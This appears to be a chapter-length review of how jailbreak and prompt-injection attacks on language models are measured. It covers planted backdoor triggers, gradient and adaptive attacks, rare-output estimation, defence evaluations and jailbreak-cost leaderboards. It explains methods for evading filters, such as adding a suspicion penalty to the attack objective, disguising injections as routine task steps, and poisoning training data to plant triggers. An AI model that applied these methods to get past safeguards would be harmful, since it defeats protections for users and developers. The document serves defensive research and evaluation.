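A tester can sometimes guarantee that a solution exists without finding one by brute force. In the main comparison in *Claudini*, each attack could use 15 tokens to make a model output ten random tokens. The researchers considered this achievable because an attacker could write out the ten tokens and use the other five to ask the model to repeat them.

The guarantee is weaker than in the GPT-2 tests because it relies on the model's ability to repeat text, without a known working input for each target. But the test takes almost no effort and works on larger models. The results suggest that gradient searches miss solutions a person could write in a minute. An input that made the model repeat the target reliably would have a loss close to zero, while the best method in the comparison had an average loss of 1.85 per token. At that loss, the model would produce all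 ten tokens about once in 100 million samples.

The repetition trick proves that a solution exists, but it also lets an attack pass the test without searching, as GPT-5.5's attack did. Even without the trick, an attack that is very good at forcing tokens can still have a poor objective for obtaining harmful replies.

### Planted backdoors

Researchers can make the test closer to a real jailbreak by training a model to stop being harmless when the input contains a secret string, called a backdoor trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find these triggers in five versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

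The organisers tampered with a quarter of Anthropic's harmlessness data, then used RLHF to train each version on the full dataset. In the tampered portion, they added a trigger to the end of the harmful requests and marked the harmful reply as preferred. Each model therefore learned to refuse ordinary harmful requests but comply when the trigger followed them. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its replies as harmful as possible across many requests.

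The organisers tested each string on 2,300 requests that the teams hadn't seen. A reward model trained on untampered data scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The table compares the top three of the 12 entries with the planted triggers.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
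| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

Krystof Mitka recovered model 4's trigger exactly and all but the last character of model 5's. TML's string for model 4 shared no tokens with the planted trigger but drew out more harmful replies, and one other team's string also outperformed the trigger on that model. A planted trigger guarantees that a working input exists, but it may not be the strongest one. Five entries had total scores above zero, so their strings had little overall effect.

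The leading teams did well partly because they could find likely trigger tokens by comparing the models' token representations. This shortcut worked because all five models came from the same original, and training on a trigger changes how a model represents the trigger's tokens. TML used it to narrow a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Mitka used a similar comparison. The organisers had also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

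A tester looking for an ordinary jailbreak has no matching set of models to compare, and an accidental weakness may not show up in such a comparison. Rando and colleagues therefore called for methods that don't rely on other models. Cod's entry is better evidence of how well general-purpose search works. It combined and mutated strings, then improved them with GCG, to find ones that made the model begin a harmful reply. The strings it found came fairly close to the planted trigger's effect on three models but had almost no effect on model 5.

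The scores have two weaknesses as a measure of attack strength. Teams could optimise against the same reward model that produced the final scores, so some strings may have exploited its mistakes. Also, in the organisers' trials, random strings lowered model 1's score from 2.8 to −0.5, so part of an entry's success on that model may have required no skill. A tester who uses planted backdoors should report the scores of random strings alongside those of the attack.

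### Solutions found with extra access

A developer can use information that real attackers lack to find a working input, then check whether the ordinary attack also finds one. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* finds the working input using checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The search begins on an early checkpoint, which is easy to attack, and the suffix found on each checkpoint becomes the starting point for the next one. The last suffix works on the finished model, which proves that a working input exists.

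The target was the harmless word "Hacked". Against SecAlign, a defence that trains models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, the attack's success rate rose from near zero with standard GCG to as high as 96% with checkpoints. The finished model was the same in both cases, so standard GCG mostly failed because it didn't find an input that worked, even though one existed. The results don't show that the remaining cases are safe, since the improved search might also have missed solutions.

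*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) also uses a harmless output, the word "purple". As researchers trained models more heavily against producing the word, GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a starting point written by hand. A tester who had stopped at the usual settings could have concluded that a model was safe when a working suffix was only harder to find.

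### Images and embeddings

Attackers can avoid the difficulty of choosing tokens if the model accepts images. Carlini and colleagues tested LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, which are open models that answer questions about pictures. They started from random noise and used PGD to adjust the pixels until the model began its reply with a chosen toxic phrase. The search succeeded every time on all four models, with a maximum of 500 steps and no practical limit on how much it could change the image.

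The changes were small even though they didn't have to be. LLaVA needed the smallest changes, between a quarter and a third of the size the other models needed on average.

These results show that a language model can produce toxic text when given a suitable input. Mini GPT-4 is especially informative because it uses Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so the same training that had withstood ARCA and GBDA failed when the attacker could alter an image's pixels.

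A successful image attack doesn't prove that a text attack exists. Before a language model processes a token, it converts it to an embedding, a long list of numbers. Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens, so it has only about 32,000 embeddings. Models that accept images convert a picture into lists of the same length, but these can fall anywhere between the embeddings of real tokens. Suppose a bakery's AI assistant reveals a secret recipe when one position in the input holds a blend of the embeddings for "butter" and "oven". A user can type either word but not the blend, and perhaps no sequence of real words has the same effect.

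Attacks that optimise embeddings directly have the same limitation. An attacker can round each optimised embedding to the nearest token, but the attack often stops working. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* gives this as a reason not to search in a continuous space. On a text-only service, a successful embedding attack shows that harmlessness training hasn't removed the behaviour, but it doesn't show that a user can elicit it.

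Carlini and colleagues presented the existence of a working text attack as a conjecture. Their evidence was that image attacks had succeeded and that text searches had failed on problems known to have solutions. Those failures showed that the searches could miss an attack, but not that one existed. GCG later proved that one existed for Vicuna by finding text that worked.

### Sanity checks on the search

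Some easier checks can reveal a faulty attack without a known solution. Zimmermann and colleagues cite one from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and others. An attack on images should always succeed when there is no limit on how much it can change them. Chat models have no exact equivalent, but the tester can let the attack use a suffix with more tokens. This gives the search more options, so if the success rate doesn't rise, the search may not be using them well.

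*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* also uses the same guide's check that an attack should succeed more often with more computation. The tester plots the success rate after, for example, 50, 100, 250 and 500 steps. If the rate is still rising at the end, the final figure underestimates what the attack can do. If it levels off far below 100%, the model may be robust or the search may be stuck, and a known-solution test can help tell which.

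A success rate that rises when an attack gets more tokens or attempts is weak evidence that the attack searches well. ARCA's pass rate nearly tripled when it had ten times the tokens, but it still missed most of the solutions. Best-of-N also succeeds more often with more attempts, even though it doesn't improve its prompts.

The tester should also measure how often an attack succeeds on new requests, not just its loss on the request used to develop it. *Claudini* reports such a test on gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The researchers measured each search method's loss on the single harmful request used to develop the new methods, then ran the method separately on 40 others. I-GCG, a refinement of GCG, did better on the original request, with a loss of 0.02 compared with 0.13 for the best method written by an AI agent. On the new requests, however,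 the agent's method had a loss of 0.23 and succeeded on 80% of them, while I-GCG had a loss of 0.91 and succeeded on 48%.

Software errors are another reason to test an attack before trusting it. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) notes that reported success rates for GCG on Llama 2 range from 23.7% to 88%. Part of the gap comes from comparing different experiments. The 88% was for a universal suffix on the requests used to build it, while Zou and colleagues reported 56% when they searched separately for each request. In the paper's own experiments, GCG succeeded about as often as the plain request on Gemma and Llama 3.1. The researchers suggest that stopping the search early may have weakened GCG slightly, and that newer models may resist it better. A test with known solutions would help show how much of such a result comes from the implementation.

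### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Besides searching for harmful inputs, researchers have tried to estimate how often harmful outputs would occur, including outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for making such estimates against known answers. They ran small language models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to measure how often each token was the most likely output. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. Each of these tokens would usually be absent from a plain sample of that size.

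One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) the new one, the estimate is the average of

[p(x)/q(x)] × 1(x)

over inputs drawn from q, where 1(x) is 1 if the rare output occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one ordinary question in a million makes the bakery's assistant say "teapot", and the tester samples those questions 1,000 times as often as normal. Out of 10,000 samples, about ten will succeed, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 10 × 0.001/10,000, which is one in a million, as it should be.

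The tester still has to find the right kind of input. One of Wu and Hilton's methods searches for it with a random walk that, like GCG, uses gradients to propose token changes. If the walk never reaches a successful input, the estimate is zero, and the tester faces the same uncertainty as after a failed attack.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an input that produces the target token. One version records the model's internal states on ordinary inputs and splits each state into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a part containing everything else. It then combines parts from different inputs and counts how many combinations would produce the target. Recording n states gives n² combinations, so 65,536 states give about 4.3 billion. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may be false.

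Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. Extrapolation avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their alternative works toward the rare output in easier steps. At each step, it keeps the internal states that pass a threshold for how close they come to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and raises the threshold. If half the states pass each of 20 thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

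When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, the new method was more accurate than extrapolation on two of three small models and about as accurate on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. That bias might suit a tester who worries about missing a catastrophe better than one who has to investigate every warning. The largest model they tested had only four layers, and the target was always a single token.

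*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a different kind of rarity, in which a single request only occasionally gets a harmful reply because replies are sampled at random. Its method alters the target model's internal states to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, samples from that version, and corrects the result with importance sampling. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would include a harmful reply only about 5% of the time.

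Developers also need to know how risk grows as more people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a harmful reply for each query in a test set, then uses the highest values to predict how high that probability would get across a much larger number of queries. The forecast assumes the later queries resemble the test queries. It can't replace a search for jailbreaks because it doesn't cover attackers who adapt their queries to the model's replies.

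## Attacks adapted to a defence

Forecasts based on ordinary queries don't account for the attackers a developer has most reason to worry about, who study a new defence and change their methods to get round it. A defence is anything added to make a chat model harder to break, such as further training, special instructions or a filter that checks messages. Developers usually report how far a defence lowers the ASR. But they often know in advance which attacks they will test it on, and stopping a few known attacks is much easier than stopping an attacker who can respond to the defence.

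### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed list of prompts, usually jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. Suppose the bakery collects 100 prompts that once drew out its biscuit recipe and trains a filter on 80 of them. The filter may also block the other 20, because they use the same few tricks. The ASR is then 0%, but only for attackers who keep using those tricks. Nasr and colleagues point out that in most machine learning, a system overfitted to known cases still has some value. In security it may have very little, because attackers look for cases it hasn't seen.

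A static list of attacks can also be too weak to test a defence. When Nasr and colleagues ran a standard prompt-injection template against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, it never succeeded, so a defence that did nothing would have had a perfect score on that test. An automated search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

Running an automated attack doesn't solve the problem if its objective ignores the defence. GCG, for example, minimises a loss L(x) that depends only on the target opening. If a filter gives each input a suspicion score D(x) and blocks anything above 0.5, GCG has no reason to keep that score low. An adaptive attacker can minimise

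L(x) + λD(x)

instead, where λ sets how much evading the filter matters. Suppose suffix A has a loss of 0.3 and a suspicion score of 0.9, while suffix B has a loss of 0.6 and a score of 0.2. Ordinary GCG prefers A, which the filter blocks. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.8, so the adapted attack prefers B. That suffix passes the filter and still gives the target opening a probability of 55%.

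A small budget causes a similar error, because a search that stops too early can also end with an ASR of 0%.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, and people can often infer them from a system's behaviour. Nasr and colleagues apply the same rule to chat models. They assume that the attacker knows the defence and has plenty of computing power, so that a failed attack reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's lack of knowledge or computing power.

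Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had already shown what happens without this assumption in research on images. They examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven made gradients useless to an attacker but left in place the errors that the gradients would have helped find. The researchers designed attacks to get around this obstacle and broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

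The designers of later defences did try to write adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got round all 13 of the defences they studied, using well-known techniques. The designers had the right tools but had not used them effectively.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

By 2025, according to Nasr and colleagues, tests of defences for language models had become worse than tests of image defences a decade earlier. Most relied on old prompts or on generic attacks with small budgets. In October of that year, the team published attacks on 12 defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. They chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence from four families:

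- Gradient search, using GCG, which they tried on only one defence because they consider such attacks unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model without safety training read the method section of the defence's paper and then made five attempts per session, with feedback after each. It had 32 sessions per sample, and training adjusted its weights towards whatever scored well.
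- Evolutionary search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. Each scenario had a limit of 800 queries.
- People, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and circuit breakers, were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks, and the team tested both on HarmBench requests. RPO adds text to the prompt, optimised to prevent harmful replies. The reinforcement-learning attack broke it on 98% of requests and GCG on 96%. Against circuit breakers, reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of requests, compared with at most 72% for IHO in a separate test with different requests and a different judge. The reinforcement-learning attack used the probabilities that the target gave to harmful text. Many commercial services don't reveal these, so an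 ordinary user couldn't run the attack unchanged against them.

The other ten defences were for prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party and not the user.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
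| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Success in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer replies that ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
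| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The MELON result directly measures how much knowing a defence's design can help an attacker. Both figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

Many of the successful injections presented the unwanted action as a routine step in the user's own task. Repeating the task did not stop them, and the filters did not flag them as unusual. Defences trained on known attacks often failed against text that imitated official system messages. The attacks that succeeded against the three prompting defences were the same kinds that succeeded without them.

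An automated score guided these searches, so some of the successes might have been scoring errors. In the StruQ tests, the attacking model learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

The human competition covered only prompt injection. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try a scenario that the search attempted in a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

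### A broken defence may still raise the cost

Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether the 12 defences could be broken, not to rank them. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the benchmarks, models and attacks differ, and they warn against comparing the numbers across defences. They also left out defences in which the assistant fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. Attacks on these are certain to fail in most of their scenarios, but such defences suit only some tasks.

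They also set no limit on what an attacker might reasonably spend. A burglar can break most locks, but some take longer than others. The study's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro contain some evidence of this difference:

| Defence | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
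| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Spotlighting made almost no difference. PIGuard more than tripled the median number of queries, and the true increase is larger because the median leaves out scenarios that the search never broke. But it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed. Results from human attackers were mixed too. In one scenario, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on. In another, the share rose for five of six models when PromptGuard was in place, probably because the participants and their effort differed.

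The "above 90%" success rate in the study's summary also depends on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, compared with 75% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these figures, but they didn't test that.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose counting the arithmetic operations used by the attack, the target and the judge, and finding the average amount of computation at which half the requests have succeeded. This measure can distinguish an assistant that reveals the bakery's recipe on the first attempt from one that reveals it on the tenth, whereas both have an ASR of 100% after ten attempts.

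A defence can increase the computation one attack needs and reduce it for another. One study compared a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training, allowing each attack ten steps. For PAIR, the extra training raised the computation needed from 31 to 45 trillion operations and lowered the final ASR from 98% to 75%. GCG never succeeded on half the requests against the original model, but it did against the version with extra training, and its final ASR rose from 36% to 67%.

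Comparisons between models of different sizes are harder to interpret. GCG took 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as with a half-billion-parameter one. But each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation because it has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the difference is due to size rather than safety.

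### Defences tested in 2026

Adaptive tests have become more common since then, and several show that results depend heavily on the choice of attack. JBShield, a jailbreak defence, blocks a prompt if two signals inside the model, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaking, are both high. Its developers adapted GCG to it and reported an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted GCG differently. Since the defence needs both signals to be high, their attack concentrated on lowering one of them while also suppressing refusal. It succeeded on an average of 46.2% of requests across five set-ups, with a highest rate of 53.4%.

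Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that checks for signs of an attack across several layers of the model. Their best attack on it, which used full knowledge of the design, had an ASR of 7% and needed 13 times as much computation. But they wrote both the defence and the attack, as JBShield's developers had.

Adapted attacks have also got past filters that compare related queries. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that one such filter limited two existing attacks to success rates of 0% and 9%, but adapted attacks got past it up to 100% of the time.

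The clearest example of two adaptive tests disagreeing comes from research on prompt injection. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained with Meta-SecAlign against three attacks. A basic adaptive attack succeeded on 5.5% of cases, less often than a set of six static templates, which succeeded on 28.9%. PISmith, which trains an attacking model against each target, succeeded on 94.0%. Against the paper's own defence, also called SecOPD, PISmith succeeded on 9.0%.

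Two months later, a team with some of the same members ran the evolutionary search from the 2025 study against SecOPD, and the search succeeded on 86.7% of cases. The search had up to 800 attempts per case, while PISmith had ten, which may explain part of the gap in their success rates.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped develop StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, reported that second result in *SecPO*. They accept that adaptive attacks break Meta-SecAlign, as the agent-written algorithms in *Claudini* also did. They blame its training, which used weak, fixed attacks and kept the model close to its original, insecure version. For the new defence, they trained a small model on the strongest of 240 attempted attacks per example, then reused those attacks to train a larger model. They also changed the training target to the reply the original model gives when no attack is present.

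The search attack, with 800 attempts per scenario, gave these results on the larger model, Qwen3.6 27B:

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| No defence | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% |
| New defence | 8.8% |

The defended model completed about as many ordinary tasks as the original, so it wasn't simply refusing to act. The average cost of a successful attack also rose from $5.92 to $34.90. However, the 8.8% success rate represents seven successes in 80 scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. The new average cost is based on the same seven cases. The defence also assumes that software identifies untrusted text for the model, so it doesn't address jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

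### When a failed attack is informative

No experiment can try every attack. Nasr and colleagues say that a test can't prove a defence is secure, so its value depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence. Readers need four kinds of information to judge that effort.

Testers should state what the attacker could see and knew. A claim about the worst case requires testing with an attacker who knows the defence's full design. An attack that fails with text-only access is little evidence about the safety of an open-weight model.

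A paper should report the attack's budget, including the number of attempts, the computation and any human time, and give the success rate at several points within that budget. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports attack success rates after five, ten and 15 rounds for a defence against an attack that disables safety-related neurons in an open model. On Llama 3 8B, the rate was 11% after five rounds and 25% after both ten and 15, compared with 81% without the defence. On Qwen3 4B, it rose from 13% to 22% and then 29%, so more rounds would probably have raised it further. A success rate that levels off doesn't prove that the defence is safe. The search used by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and they suspect that several fresh starts would have worked better than one long run.

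The same attack, with the same budget, also has to succeed on the undefended model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks averaged an ASR of 3.75% against its defence on Llama 3.1 8B. But they averaged about 14% without the defence, so most of their failures had another cause. The fall from about 32% to 2.9% on Qwen3 4B is better evidence. The 81.3% in the tests by Chen and colleagues is better still, because the attack could clearly break the model before they added the defence.

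An attack that often succeeds without the defence may still be unsuited to the defence, as the example of GCG and a perplexity filter shows. Testers can check the adapted attack on a problem with a known solution, for instance by planting a weakness in the defended model. They should also try more than one kind of attack, since SecOPD resisted one kind and failed against another.

Finally, people who didn't build the defence should attack it. Developers know its weak points best, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time trying to break it by hand. But developers have a reason to stop once their attacks fail, and they may overlook the same weakness when attacking the defence that they overlooked when designing it. Outsiders need the code, a description of the defence and an easy way to send it queries. Chen and colleagues had some help of this kind, because Chawin Sitawarin, who built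 the search attack for the 2025 study, also worked on the new defence. The team has released the defended model and a cheaper version of the attack, which costs less than $200 to run on all 80 scenarios, so other teams can test the defence.

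## Measurements on deployed chat services

Outsiders can test a published defence if its designers release the code. But a commercial chat service gives outsiders only black-box access, and the developer surrounds the model with other protections.

### What changes when the service is closed

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review of developers' practices, describes five kinds of protection. Developers can shape the model itself by filtering its training data and training it further after pretraining. Once the model is deployed, they can monitor its use and control who has access. They can also test the model before release to help decide how to release it.

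If the bakery's assistant returns no recipe, the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the question, or another filter may have stopped the answer. A test of the service therefore measures the protection the public gets, which may be much stronger than the model's own harmlessness. The result can also depend on whether the tester uses the developer's app or its API, the interface that other programs use, because the two may have different filters.

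Developers can also suspend accounts, as OpenAI did during the IHO experiments. Suspensions interrupt research, but they slow real attackers too, so a test conducted with the developer's permission leaves out one of the service's protections.

Results also go out of date. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A published success rate may reflect a weakness the developer has since fixed, or one it never heard about.

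### Measures that disagree

Testers of deployed services have used several measures, and these can rank the same services differently. Suppose the bakery is choosing between three assistants:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed on the first attempt | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Wordings that unlock nearly every recipe | None | 1 in 100 | None |
| Harmless baking questions answered | 98% | 98% | 0% |

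Assistant B looks safer than A on first attempts, but an attacker who tries about 100 wordings on B will probably find one that gets it to give nearly every recipe. A's failures are scattered and hard to reuse. Assistant C scores perfectly on both measures of safety because it never answers anything.

### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable method that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Running every attack on every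 request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages:

1. Try each attack on eight requests per subject, and keep it for that subject if at least four succeed.
2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests, and keep those that succeed on at least half.
3. Run the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the subject, and call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75%.

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one subject.

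| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert's attacks mostly exploited the same weak subjects that the random search had found.

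The last column is the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and ten near-copies of a single idea lower the average without adding new weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second figure, for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success. Roughly,

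cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate,

with a correction for near-copies. If an attempt on the bakery's assistant costs $0.05, one wording in 50 is reliable and each wording needs 12 attempts on average, the cost is 0.05 × 50 × 12 = $30.

In the four subjects where the random search found universal jailbreaks, this second method puts the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The headline claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore depends on the simpler average. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists cyber as Grok's cheapest subject, at $24, but under the second method it is the most expensive of the four. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini under both methods.

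The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every subject. The technical report doesn't support this, because it found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What the $14,000 figure means

FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than about $14,200, if one exists. The estimate uses a statistical rule for events that never occur in a sample. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all such attacks are. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 attacks on average to find one.

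The bound is rough because it is the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates first, even though screening cut the estimated cost by more than three-quarters wherever the researchers found a universal jailbreak. It also applies only to attackers who draw random combinations from FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies because running them on so many requests would have cost too much, but they note that such attacks can work well against the most robust models.

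The judge also made universal jailbreaks hard to detect. In a check on 600 replies, it counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If these error rates were the same for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, even a perfect attack would score only about 67%. The rates must vary somewhat, since the expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. But the judge may partly explain why biology looked so well defended.

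Services do better on the leaderboard if they block known techniques in many combinations. Isolated failures, however serious, do not count against them as long as no single attack works on most requests.

### The chance of a break on the first attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* penalises isolated failures. For 54 models, it reports the chance that an attack seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds on a single attempt. The table shows three models released in November 2026.

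| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Allowing one attempt gives every model the same number of chances to fail, so no result looks worse just because the tester tried longer. Some attempts are conversations with several turns. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether each request is clearly harmful.

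A first-attempt rate doesn't show how quickly success grows with more attempts, or whether an attacker can reuse a successful attack. Gray Swan's public competitions give some idea of what persistent people can do. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded, but they averaged 133 breaks each. The rate per message combines people who never succeed with people who succeed repeatedly, who are the greater threat to developers.

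The most resistant model in that competition, GPT-6.1 Terra, broke on 0.3% of attempts. If participants had divided their messages evenly between the models, that rate would still have produced about 650 breaks.

### Hours of expert time

Another measure is how long a skilled person needs to find a working attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that this took five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, although the testers eventually broke every system. More capable models weren't much harder to break, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvements to engineering effort.

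Expert time is how long an expert needs to break a service, so each extra hour of resistance improves the service's score, even if it eventually fails. But the score depends on the expert's skill and tools, and on whether timing ends at the first harmful reply or when the expert has found a reliable method. It also measures the time needed to discover an attack, which only the first attacker has to spend.

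FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, shows how little effort attackers may need when they can reuse an earlier jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports the test, which used DeepSeek's official API. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three attacks succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every subject. One was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort, compared with 45 and 150 minutes for the other two.

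The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured on older models gave little protection here. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found this loss disappears as models become more capable.

Struppek and colleagues stress that developers can't repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model. But this test used DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter for a jailbreak that was already public. The service would have had a perfect score on a test limited to direct requests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have had a nearly perfect one.

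### Two verdicts on the same Claude models

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested two of the models on which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreaks, and obtained hundreds of harmful replies from each. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), first published in June, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of attack. TAP and PAIR revise their prompts in response to the target's replies, PAP rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive, and h4rm3l combines fixed disguises, such as encoding the text.

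In the first version, a reply counted as harmful if two of three judge models agreed that it was. This gave 1,620 harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.8 and 702 from Claude Fable 5. But one judge had rated at least 99% of the replies it saw as harmful, so in practice a reply needed only one more vote. A later revision required agreement from four of five judges, which lowered the totals to 1,315 and 620. It also added a newer model, Fable 5.1.

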